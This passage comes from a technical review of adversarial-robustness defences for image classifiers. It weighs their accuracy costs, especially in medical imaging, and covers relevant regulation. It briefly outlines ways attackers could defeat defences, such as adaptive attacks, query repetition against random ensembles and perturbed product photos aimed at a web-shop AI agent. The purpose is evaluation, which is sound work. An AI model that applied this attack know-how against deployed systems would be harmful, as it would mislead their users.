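More noise hides more of the image, so clean accuracy falls steadily. Even the lowest noise level reduces it by about 10 points on CIFAR-10, if we take 93% as typical for an undefended network. Too little noise makes large radii impossible to certify. Even if all 100,000 noisy copies get the same label, the program can show only that the probability of that label is above 0.99993, which limits the radius to about 3.8 times the noise level σ.

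The guarantee also covers the whole of the usual L∞ budget for very few images. That budget allows every value of a CIFAR-10 image to change by 8/255, which gives a total L2 change of about 1.74. Even at the smaller radius of 1.5, the best of these classifiers had a certified accuracy of 14%.

Added noise reduces accuracy less on larger images. Averaging each block of four pixels halves the noise, so a classifier that does this can use twice the noise and certify twice the radius with no loss of accuracy compared with one that receives the smaller image. This probably helps explain why certified accuracy at a radius of 1.0 is higher on ImageNet than on CIFAR-10, even though ImageNet has many more classes.

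A user who wants a label without a certificate needs far fewer copies. With 100 copies and σ at 0.25, an ImageNet prediction took 0.15 seconds and was correct 65% of the time, but the program gave no answer for 12% of images. It would have mislabelled most of those anyway. An attacker could increase the share of unanswered images by altering them so that the vote is nearly tied.

### A different noise level for each image

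Some images remain recognisable under heavier noise than others, so a single noise level suits few of them. *Dual Randomized Smoothing* (Sun, Mao and Vechev, 2025) adds a second network that chooses a noise level of 0.25, 0.5 or 1.0 for each image. An attacker might try to change that choice, so the second network also votes over noisy copies and gets its own certified radius. The final radius is the smaller of the two.

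The table gives results on CIFAR-10. Every classifier listed uses a diffusion model to remove the noise from each copy before classifying it, a method Carlini and colleagues introduced in 2023.

| Noise σ | Clean | Certified at 0.5 | Certified at 0.75 | Certified at 1.25 | Certified at 1.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 for all images | 86.61% | 57.02% | 35.30% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.5 for all images | 73.49% | 49.46% | 38.20% | 19.54% | 0% |
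| 1.0 for all images | 47.98% | 32.17% | 25.16% | 14.49% | 7.32% |
| Chosen for each image | 70.53% | 45.27% | 34.15% | 17.84% | 8.83% |

Sun and colleagues' method chooses the noise level for each image. In their table, a fixed level of 0.5 gave higher clean accuracy, and higher certified accuracy up to a radius of 1.25, even though only the variable-noise classifier had been fine-tuned for the task. Their method did better only at radii too large for the 0.5 level to certify, where fewer than one image in ten had a certificate. These results don't fully support their claim that the method performs well at both small and large radii in a way that no fixed level can.

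The pattern on ImageNet is similar. The variable-noise classifier had 74.0% clean accuracy and 60.6% certified accuracy at a radius of 0.5, compared with 74.4% and 64.4% for a fixed noise level of 0.5. At a radius of 2.0, its certified accuracy was 17.0%, compared with 24.0% for a fixed level of 1.0, and a fixed level of 0.5 could certify nothing. On CIFAR-10, certification with 10,000 noisy copies took 22.58 seconds per image, compared with 14.07 for ordinary smoothing.

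Better denoising and larger networks have recovered more of the lost accuracy. Clean accuracy rose from 77% in the 2019 experiment to 86.61% on CIFAR-10 with σ at 0.25, and from 57% to 74.4% on ImageNet with σ at 0.5. Part of the original loss therefore came from the networks of the time and not from smoothing itself.

Smoothing still loses more accuracy than adversarial training at the same L2 budget of 0.5. The adversarially trained CIFAR-10 models on RobustBench averaged 91.79% clean and 76.36% robust accuracy, compared with 86.61% clean and 57.02% certified accuracy with smoothing. The gap in robustness may be smaller than it looks, because certified accuracy is a lower bound on robust accuracy and the AutoAttack figure is an upper bound.

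### Cleaning the input

Input cleaning tries to remove the attacker's change before the image reaches the classifier. There are three common methods:

- JPEG compression describes each small block of the image as a sum of wave patterns and rounds their strengths, which discards faint detail.
- Bit-depth reduction rounds every pixel value to one of a few levels. With 3 bits, there are 8 levels.
- Diffusion purification adds enough random noise to drown out the attacker's change, then uses a diffusion model to remove the noise and produce a natural-looking image.

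Defences that clean an image before classifying it can discard real detail along with the attack. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) compared how cleaning methods respond to small changes and found that they mostly smooth the attacker's change into something less harmful and rarely restore the original image. JPEG compression left clean images nearly unchanged, but diffusion models altered them noticeably.

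Diffusion purification also trades clean accuracy for robustness. *Gradient-Free Adversarial Purification with Diffusion Models* (2025) lists results for DiffPure at two noise levels. The higher level lowered clean accuracy from 91.38% to 89.23% and raised robust accuracy from 77.62% to 81.56%.

*Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification* measured the loss for an AI agent that looks at a web-shop page and picks one of five products. The attacker could change one product's photograph by up to 64/255, a visible amount. The table compares attackers who didn't know about the purification defence with attackers who did.

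| Cleaning method | Clean accuracy lost | Robust accuracy, attacker unaware | Robust accuracy, attacker aware |
|---|---|---|---|
| JPEG, quality 60 | 3.0 points | 40.0% | 8.3% |
| Bit depth, 3 bits | 3.0 points | 36.7% | Not tested |
| Diffusion, standard noise | 3.0 points | 87.5% | 57.5% |
| Diffusion, more noise | 5.3 points | 89.2% | 80.8% |

Diffusion purification kept much more of its robustness than JPEG compression, and adding noise helped further but lowered clean accuracy by about 2 more points. With only 60 attacked pages, the 57.5% could be anywhere from 45% to 70%. The attack may also have been too weak. BPDA, the usual way around a cleaning step, treats the step as if it left the image unchanged. According to *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses*, that is nearly true of JPEG compression but not of diffusion. An attacker has to compute gradients through the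 diffusion model instead, and *NADD* (2026) notes that this model can take several hundred steps to clean one image.

Retests of earlier diffusion defences give reason for caution. DiffPure did far worse on retesting than its designers had reported. *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models* cites a separate reassessment that put the robust accuracy of diffusion purification at 45.83%.

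Accuracy on clean inputs falls most when the answer depends on small details. When the same agent answered questions about text in photographs, diffusion purification at full resolution lowered its accuracy by 4.0 points. Many purifiers first shrink the image to 256 by 256 pixels, the input size of their diffusion model, and doing so lowered accuracy by 35.7 points. On the shop pages, cleaning only the product photographs lowered accuracy as much as cleaning the whole page, because the agent's choice depended on the photographs.

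The delay can also be long. Making one cleaned copy of a web-shop page took 45.57 seconds with the purifier's original 200 steps and 1.05 seconds with a four-step version, which lost no more accuracy than the original. The agent combined its answers for four copies, so each decision took about 3 minutes with the original and 4 seconds with the four-step version. For the photographs of text, it took a vote over 20 copies at 1.41 seconds each, or about 28 seconds per question.

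### Detectors and false alarms

A detector flags inputs that appear to have been attacked, so that the system can reject them or send them to a person. It leaves the classifier and its labels unchanged, but it raises false alarms on ordinary inputs. If attacks are rare, nearly all of its alarms will be false.

Suppose 1 input in 10,000 is an attack, and a detector catches 95% of attacks and wrongly flags 1% of ordinary inputs. Among a million inputs there are 100 attacks, and the detector catches 95 of them. It also flags 9,999 of the 999,900 ordinary inputs. Only 95 of its 10,094 alarms are genuine, or fewer than 1 in 100. In general, the share of genuine alarms is

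p·d / (p·d + (1 − p)·f),

where p is the share of inputs that are attacks, d the detection rate and f the false-alarm rate. For half the alarms to be genuine in this example, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.01%. If attacks made up 1% of inputs instead, about half the alarms would already be genuine.

In *Robust Detection of Directional Adversarial Attacks in Deep Neural Networks*, Malatyński and Jaworek-Korjakowska propose a detector for medical images. It works as follows:

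1. Classify the image and record the predicted probability of disease.
2. Add a little random noise, classify the image again and record how far the probability moves. Do this eight times and take the median.
3. Flag the image if the movement is more than twice the standard deviation of the movements seen with clean images.

The idea is that noise disrupts an attacker's carefully computed change much more than the picture itself, so the prediction for an attacked image moves back towards the true class. The researchers tested three networks on chest X-rays, brain MRI scans and retinal photographs, with four kinds of attack. On average, the detector caught 94.8% of attacked images and flagged 3.0% of clean ones. A hospital that took 1,000 scans a day would get about 30 false alarms daily. If 1 scan in 10,000 were an attack, the hospital would get about one genuine alarm and 300 false ones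 every ten days.

These averages leave out failed attacks and images that the network had already misclassified. With both included, detection of attacked chest X-rays fell to 86.1% for one network, though missing a failed attack does little harm. When the researchers kept only the 429 of 624 images whose predictions were close to the correct label, detection rose to 98.0% and false alarms fell to 1.8%. A hospital couldn't select images this way because it wouldn't know the correct labels.

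Malatyński and Jaworek-Jakowska describe their detector as resistant to adaptive attacks, but they didn't test any. The attacks they ran stopped as soon as the label changed, which left each image just across the class boundary, where a little noise could push it back. An attacker could push the image further past the boundary, or use Expectation Over Transformation to find a change that keeps working when noise is added. The 94.8% therefore applies to attackers who don't know about the detector.

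### Ensembles against query attacks

An ensemble combines several classifiers, so an attacker has to fool enough of them at once. Some ensembles also choose their members at random for each input. The answers then vary between queries, which makes it harder for an attacker to locate the class boundary.

In June 2026, Memarzadehsaghezi, Madani and colleagues tested such a design in *Robust Ensemble of Selectively Strengthened and Augmented Predictors*. They trained ten classifiers, each on a different subset of the input features and with random noise added to the training data. About three of the ten, picked at random, classify each input. The attacker sees only the label and uses binary search along many directions to find the decision boundary.

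| Classifier | Clean accuracy | Attack success |
|---|---|---|
| Single undefended classifier | 94.2% | 100% |
| Full ensemble | 96.5% | 32.49% |
| Ensemble without random choice of members | 96.5% | 35.63% |
| Ensemble without feature selection | 91.7% | 51.45% |

The ensemble appears to improve both robustness and clean accuracy, but the evidence is thin. The dataset had only 600 artificial examples with ten features each, so the gain of 2.3 percentage points in clean accuracy amounts to at most 14 more examples classified correctly. Memarzadehsaghezi and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't yet tested real data or compared their ensemble with other defences.

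Choosing ensemble members at random is supposed to confuse the attacker, but it lowered the attack's success rate by only about 3 percentage points. Binary search relies on consistent answers, and an attacker could restore some consistency by repeating each query and taking the most common label. Attacks on the ensemble needed more queries than attacks on the single classifier in 78% of cases, but they were still possible. Honest users may also notice the randomness, since the same input can get different labels on different days.

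### Limits on queries

A service can also limit how many inputs each user submits. This doesn't affect the accuracy of any single answer, but it slows down honest users with a lot of data. With a limit of 1,000 queries a day, a photo archive would need 50 days to classify 50,000 pictures.

The same limit would stop only some attacks. Measuring one full gradient for a 224 by 224 colour image would take about 300 days, while running 10,000 iterations of Square Attack would take about ten days. An attacker with many accounts could divide the work among them, and a transfer attack needs no queries to the target. REPLICANT, the attack on Android malware detectors, needed fewer than eight queries per file on average, so any limit low enough to stop it would make the service useless to most customers.

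If a classifier returns only labels, without scores, an attacker needs about 10 to 20 times as many queries for each rough gradient estimate. This also hurts honest users, many of whom use the scores to decide which answers a person should check.

### The costs compared

The table lists these defences alongside adversarial training. The accuracy figures show the kind of drawback each defence has, but they can't be used to rank the defences because they come from different tasks and attacks.

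| Defence | Guarantee | Cost on clean inputs | Running cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | None | About 8 points of accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 | None per input, but training takes about 8 to 11 times the computation |
| Randomized smoothing | Proof for L2 changes within a radius, with 99.9% confidence | Accuracy of 83% to 47% on CIFAR-10 as noise rises from 0.12 to 1.0 | 100 model runs for a label, 100,100 for a certificate |
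| Smoothing with noise chosen per image | Same kind of proof | Accuracy of 70.5% on CIFAR-10 | About 60% more time than ordinary smoothing |
| JPEG compression or lower bit depth | None | 3 points on web-shop pages | Very small |
| Diffusion purification | None | 3 to 5 points on web-shop pages, and up to 36 on text if the image is shrunk | 1 to 46 seconds per cleaned copy |
| Noise-based detector | None | False alarms on 3.0% of clean medical images | 9 model runs per image |
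| Random ensemble | None | None found, on 600 artificial points | About 3 small models per input |
| Query limits | None | None | Delays for honest heavy users |

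## Weighing the cost, with medical imaging as the example

Whether a defended classifier makes fewer mistakes overall than an undefended one depends on the share of inputs that are attacks. Which of the two does less harm also depends on the consequences of each kind of mistake.

### The break-even share

Let p be the share of inputs that are attacks. Suppose that replacing an undefended model with a robust one lowers clean accuracy by L points and raises accuracy on attacked inputs by G points. The robust model then adds errors in proportion to (1 − p) × L and avoids errors in proportion to p × G. The two are equal when

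p = L / (L + G).

If attacks make up more than this share, the robust model makes fewer errors.

The most robust CIFAR-10 model on RobustBench for perturbations of up to 8/255 has 93.6% clean and 75.28% robust accuracy. The table compares it with two of Bunzel's undefended references: WideResNet-40-8, which is a smaller but related model, and the best published model. The comparison is made on the assumption that both references misclassify every attacked image.

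| Undefended model | Clean accuracy | L | G | Break-even share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WideResNet-40-8 | 95.34% | 1.74 | 75.28 | 2.3% |
| Best published model | 99.50% | 5.90 | 75.28 | 7.3% |

If 1% of 100,000 images are attacks, WideResNet-40-8 makes about 5,610 errors and the robust model about 6,580, so the defence adds nearly 1,000 errors. If 5% are attacks, the totals are about 9,430 and 7,320, so the defence prevents more than 2,000 errors.

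Raff and colleagues' simpler formula gives lower thresholds, 1.8% and 5.9%, because it assumes that a robust model is as accurate on attacks as on other inputs. The thresholds in the table may still be too low, because the true G may be smaller. AutoAttack gives only an upper limit on robust accuracy, and real attackers may exceed the budget or lack the access needed to fool an undefended model every time.

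Bunzel compares the lost accuracy to an insurance premium. He suggests that a loss of 2 points may be acceptable, while a loss of 10 may make a model unusable. A gain of 75 points on attacked inputs offsets those losses when attacks make up 2.6% and 11.8% of inputs, respectively. If all errors do equal harm and only one input in 1,000 is an attack, even a 2-point loss outweighs the gain.

### Unequal harm and an unknown share

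Suppose an error on an attacked input does k times as much harm as any other error. The break-even share becomes

p = L / (L + k × G).

| Harm from an error on an attack | Against WideResNet-40-8 | Against the best published model |
|---|---|---|
| Same as any other error | 2.3% | 7.3% |
| 10 times as much | 0.23% | 0.78% |
| 100 times as much | 0.023% | 0.078% |

The choice of k therefore matters far more than one or two percentage points of clean accuracy. It also requires a judgement about harm that benchmarks cannot provide.

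A company or hospital rarely knows p either. It can still decide using a rough estimate, because expected harm rises linearly with p, so only the average of the plausible values, weighted by their probability, matters. For example, if it thinks there is a 90% chance of no attacks and a 10% chance that attacks will make up 5% of inputs, the average is 0.5%. That is too low to justify the defence if all errors do equal harm. If errors on attacks do ten times the harm, 0.5% is high enough to justify the defence when compared with WideResNet-40-8, but not when compared with the best published model.

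The estimate should also allow for attackers' response, since removing a defence could itself raise p.

### A measured loss of about three points

The clearest recent figures for medicine come from a model that answers questions about medical images. In *SafeMed-R1*, Pramana, Ray and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Qwen3-VL-4B, an open vision-language model, on about 71,000 pairs of images and questions covering eight kinds of image, including CT scans, X-rays and retinal photographs. They tested it on another 17,662 pairs.

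One version of the model answers directly. The other writes out its reasoning first and had a second stage of training, in which a separate model scored the quality of that reasoning. For the defended versions, the researchers ran PGD attacks during every training stage. The table gives accuracy averaged over the eight kinds of image.

| Version | Clean, undefended | Clean, defended | PGD, undefended | PGD, defended | Break-even share |
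|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 95.43% | 92.77% | 26.07% | 82.27% | 4.5% |
| Reasoning first | 94.25% | 91.47% | 25.14% | 84.45% | 4.5% |

If a hospital used such a model on 50,000 images a year, about 2,250 of them would have to be attacks before the defence reduced the number of errors. If an error on an attack did 100 times as much harm as any other error, about 24 attacks would be enough for the defence to reduce the total harm.

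The loss was uneven across image types. In the version that reasons first, accuracy on ultrasound fell from 96.93% to 90.05%, while accuracy on retinal photographs rose from 90.57% to 93.68%. A clinic that reads only ultrasound would lose nearly 7 percentage points of accuracy rather than 3.

Before any medical training, Qwen3-VL-4B scored 78.00% on clean images and 59.50% under PGD. Ordinary fine-tuning for direct answers raised clean accuracy by 17 points but lowered accuracy under attack by 33 points. Li and colleagues found a similar but smaller trade-off when they fine-tuned networks on photographs.

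The robust accuracy figures are probably too high. Full-access PGD reduced the accuracy of Finlayson and colleagues' medical classifiers to 0%, but the undefended model here still got a quarter of its answers right under attack, which suggests the attack was weak. A stronger one might lower the defended scores too. Pramana and colleagues acknowledge that they tested only PGD attacks on the image, not attacks on the text or adaptive attacks on the reasoning. Their design also includes randomized smoothing, but they say certification takes a lot of computation for large models and leave it as an open problem.

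The paper suggests that explicit reasoning helps the model resist attack, since the defended version that reasons first scored 2 points higher under PGD. But that version also had an extra stage of adversarial training, which could explain the difference. Among the undefended models, the one that reasons first did slightly worse.

Adversarial fine-tuning took 192 hours for each kind of image, a third more than the 144 hours for ordinary fine-tuning. This is far less than the eight- to elevenfold increase in computation typical of PGD training on CIFAR-10. Only half of the batches in the first stage of fine-tuning contained attacks, and each attack took only 5 steps.

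*Adversarial attacks and adversarial robustness in computational pathology* reports smaller losses for classifiers of tissue images. Adversarial training lowered the clean AUC from 0.960 to 0.954 for classifying kidney cancers and from 0.782 to 0.754 on a second task. Under PGD, the defended kidney cancer classifier's AUC was between 0.951 and 0.932, depending on the strength of the attack. The perturbation budget in training was only 0.0015, or about 0.4/255.

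### Trials that report no loss

Several teams have reported that robust training does not reduce accuracy in medical imaging. This may be true for their tasks, but most of these trials would have had trouble detecting a loss of two or three points.

Han, Nebelung and colleagues (2021), in *Advancing diagnostic performance and clinical usability of neural networks via adversarial training*, trained ResNet-50 networks on knee MRI scans, CT images of lung tumours and 191,027 chest X-rays. Standard adversarial training significantly lowered the AUC on the small MRI and CT collections and lowered it less on the X-rays. The researchers then gave the network separate batch-normalisation layers for clean and attacked images. With this change, they found no significant difference in AUC from undefended networks on any of the three collections.

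The main X-ray test set had only 202 scans, so an accuracy of about 90% has a margin of error of about 4 points either way, and a loss of 3 points could easily go unnoticed. Han and colleagues also counted a difference as significant only if its p-value was below 0.001, a much stricter limit than the usual 0.05. A strict limit guards against false claims of a difference, but it also makes "no significant difference" weak evidence that accuracy stayed the same. In *SafeMed-R1*, the margin of error is less than half a point, and the loss is clear.

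Han and colleagues also tested their networks on 22,433 X-rays from another institution. On these X-rays, the network with two sets of layers was slightly less accurate than the undefended one for some conditions, including an enlarged heart and fluid in the lungs. The researchers suggest that the two collections differ in brightness, and that robust training needs more data to cope with such differences.

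Another problem is that the clean accuracy comes from one set of layers and the robustness from the other, and a hospital couldn't choose the right set for each image. AR-AT avoids this by using only the layers trained on attacked images, but Han and colleagues' claim of equal accuracy depends on the clean layers. The pathology study also tried two sets of layers, but the protection was no better than with ordinary adversarial training and the clean AUC was lower, at 0.946. The study reports that this was not significantly worse than the undefended 0.960, but the margin of error was 0.028.

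Han and colleagues found a benefit of robust training that doesn't depend on attacks. They made maps of the pixels that most affected each network's output, and six radiologists rated from 0 to 5 how well the maps pointed to the disease. For X-rays, the average was 0.57 for the undefended network and 2.69 for the defended network that had two sets of layers. If such maps helped doctors catch the software's mistakes, robust training could be worthwhile even with no attackers. They leave that question to future research.

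In June 2026, Balli, Stendardo and colleagues in Italy reported similar success with a much narrower task. Their paper, *Adversarial robustness of a U-Net-based model observer for CT protocol optimization*, studied software that stands in for human readers when a hospital checks CT image quality. Given scans of a plastic block with small cylinders inside, the software gives a confidence score from 0 to 3 that a cylinder is present and marks the cylinder's position. Hospitals can use the results to find the lowest radiation dose that still gives usable images.

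Adversarial training reduced the success rate of Carlini and Wagner's attack on the ratings from 52% to 7%. The software's ability to detect and locate cylinders did not change significantly. This is good evidence that adversarial training can add robustness with little loss of accuracy on a simple task, much as it does on MNIST. The task was simple because the block and the scanner were the same throughout, and a plastic cylinder varies far less than a tumour.

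The size of the gain in robustness is less certain. Carlini and Wagner's attack has no fixed budget, so it should fool an undefended network on almost every image, but here it failed on nearly half. The software gives its rating as a single number, which the researchers had to convert into scores for four classes before running the attack, and this conversion may have made the search harder. They didn't try PGD or AutoAttack. Under FGSM, the defended software resisted almost all changes below 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1, but around 0.1 the attack still succeeded about 60% of the time.

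The results can also vary within a single study. In *Robust Training with Data Augmentation for Medical Imaging Classification*, Martínez-Martínez, Brown and colleagues (2025) found that adversarial training did not reduce clean accuracy on 6,432 chest X-rays but did reduce it on 3,119 ultrasound images. For most perturbation budgets tested on mammograms, it improved robustness by 5 points or less. The training budget for mammograms was 0.15, while even the undefended network stayed above 50% accuracy until the budget reached 5. Training against such small changes should have little effect on clean accuracy, but it also provides little protection.

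A small training budget could also explain part of why accuracy fell so little elsewhere. Han and colleagues trained with a budget of 0.005, or about 1.3/255. In Hou and Liu's CIFAR-10 experiment, training with a budget of 1/255 lowered clean accuracy by only 2 points. A small budget may be reasonable in medicine, where very small changes can fool an undefended network, but it doesn't cover larger changes.

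Martínez-Martínez and colleagues also found that networks with only adversarial training remained sensitive to changes in X-ray contrast. A hospital that buys a new scanner may face such changes every day, and a defence against attackers won't necessarily help.

### What a weak attack can hide

If a test attack is too weak, a model may seem to need no defence. Hasan, Alghamdi and Nayeem (2026), in *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness and Clinical Safety of Quantized Hierarchical Transformers*, examined models that detect malaria in images of blood cells and are small enough for portable microscopes. They wanted to know whether compressing a model, by storing its weights as 8-bit integers, also protects it. They did not train any model to be robust.

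Compression hardly affected the accuracy of Hasan and colleagues' main model, which stayed at about 98%. Under FGSM, the compressed model kept 68% accuracy and the original only 15%, so compression seemed to provide a defence with almost no loss of accuracy. Under 20 steps of PGD with a budget of 0.03, or about 8/255, both fell to 0%. Hasan and colleagues attribute the FGSM result to gradient masking. In their published procedure, however, the gradients came from the uncompressed model, so the result may only show that a one-step attack on that model transferred poorly to the compressed one.

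They also attacked the model indirectly, with images made using a different type of network. The compressed model still classified 81% of these correctly, even with a budget of 0.1. A defence therefore has much less accuracy to recover in a hospital whose likely attackers can't obtain the model. Suppose it lowered clean accuracy by 3 points and raised accuracy on such images from 81% to 90%. It would reduce total errors only if attacks made up more than 25% of inputs.

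Other defences have drawbacks that matter more on a portable device than on a server. The compressed model takes about 0.1 seconds per image, but randomized smoothing with 100 noisy copies would take about 10 seconds, which Hasan and colleagues consider too slow for rapid screening.

### Three points in a screening programme

Suppose 10,000 people attend cancer screening and 100 of them have cancer. A loss of "three points" can mean different things:

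- If the classifier's sensitivity (the share of cancers it detects) falls by 3 points, it misses 3 more cancers.
- If its specificity (the share of healthy people it clears) falls by 3 points, it recalls 297 more healthy people for further tests.

If both fall, there are 300 more errors and accuracy drops by 3 points. The same drop could come from 300 more false recalls and no more missed cancers, or from dozens more missed cancers and a smaller increase in false recalls. Accuracy is of little use for judging screening because cancer is rare. A classifier that cleared everyone would be 99% accurate and miss all 100 cancers.

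The 3 missed cancers and the 297 recalls do equal harm if missing a cancer is as bad as 99 unnecessary recalls. If missing a cancer is worse than that, the loss of sensitivity matters more. A hospital can also lower the score at which the classifier reports cancer, which catches more cancers but recalls more healthy people. A useful trial would therefore report sensitivity and specificity at the threshold a hospital would use. Pramana and colleagues report only accuracy. Han and colleagues compared both measures and found no significant difference, but their 202 scans included few patients with any one disease.

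The share of scans that must be attacked for a defence to break even depends on which images attackers choose. Suppose a defence lowers sensitivity and specificity by 3 points each and raises accuracy on attacked images by 57 points, close to the figures for *SafeMed-R1*. If all errors count equally, the defence breaks even when 5% of scans are attacked, or 500 out of 10,000.

If attackers only want to hide cancers, and missed cancers are all that matters, the defence breaks even when 5 of the 100 cancer scans are attacks. It misses an extra 3% of the other 95, or 2.85 cancers, and catches 57% of the 5, which is also 2.85. If the 297 extra recalls count as much as 3 missed cancers, the threshold rises to 10 scans. That is 10% of the cancer scans but only 0.1% of everyone screened, so the share of inputs that are attacks can be misleading unless it is clear which inputs are counted.

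These numbers hold only if the software decides alone. A radiologist who also reads the scans would catch some of the extra errors and some of the attacks.

Hasan and colleagues argue against trading accuracy for robustness. They imagine a defence that lowers the accuracy of malaria diagnosis from 98% to 92%, and argue that in rural clinics the missed diagnoses would kill patients now, while the attack it protects against may never come. The 6-point loss is hypothetical and about twice the loss in *SafeMed-R1*, but the argument doesn't depend on the exact figure, because the loss of clean accuracy affects every patient from the first day, while the benefit depends on attacks that nobody has yet documented in medicine. They recommend checking inputs and verifying data cryptographically instead, which would leave the classifier's accuracy unchanged.

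### What the rules require

Regulators have begun to name evasion attacks as a risk, but the main texts in Europe and the United States don't set a minimum robust accuracy.

Article 15 of the European Union's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Where appropriate, their makers must take measures against several kinds of attack, including "inputs designed to cause the AI model to make a mistake". The article allows measures that prevent, detect or respond to attacks, so it doesn't require adversarial training. Makers must also state the system's accuracy in its instructions, so buyers would see a loss of clean accuracy.

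Under the Act as adopted in 2024, medical software generally counts as high-risk if an outside body has to assess it before sale. The duties for high-risk systems do not apply yet. An amendment that took effect in July 2026 moved them to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA)'s January 2025 draft guidance, *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions*, includes model evasion among the security threats that device makers should consider. FDA guidance doesn't bind manufacturers, and the draft doesn't specify what attack a device must withstand, the attack's budget, or the score the device must reach.

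Vassilev and colleagues wrote a taxonomy, also voluntary, for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. They warn that a system optimised for adversarial robustness may be less accurate and less fair, and that an organisation may have to decide which of these properties to put first.
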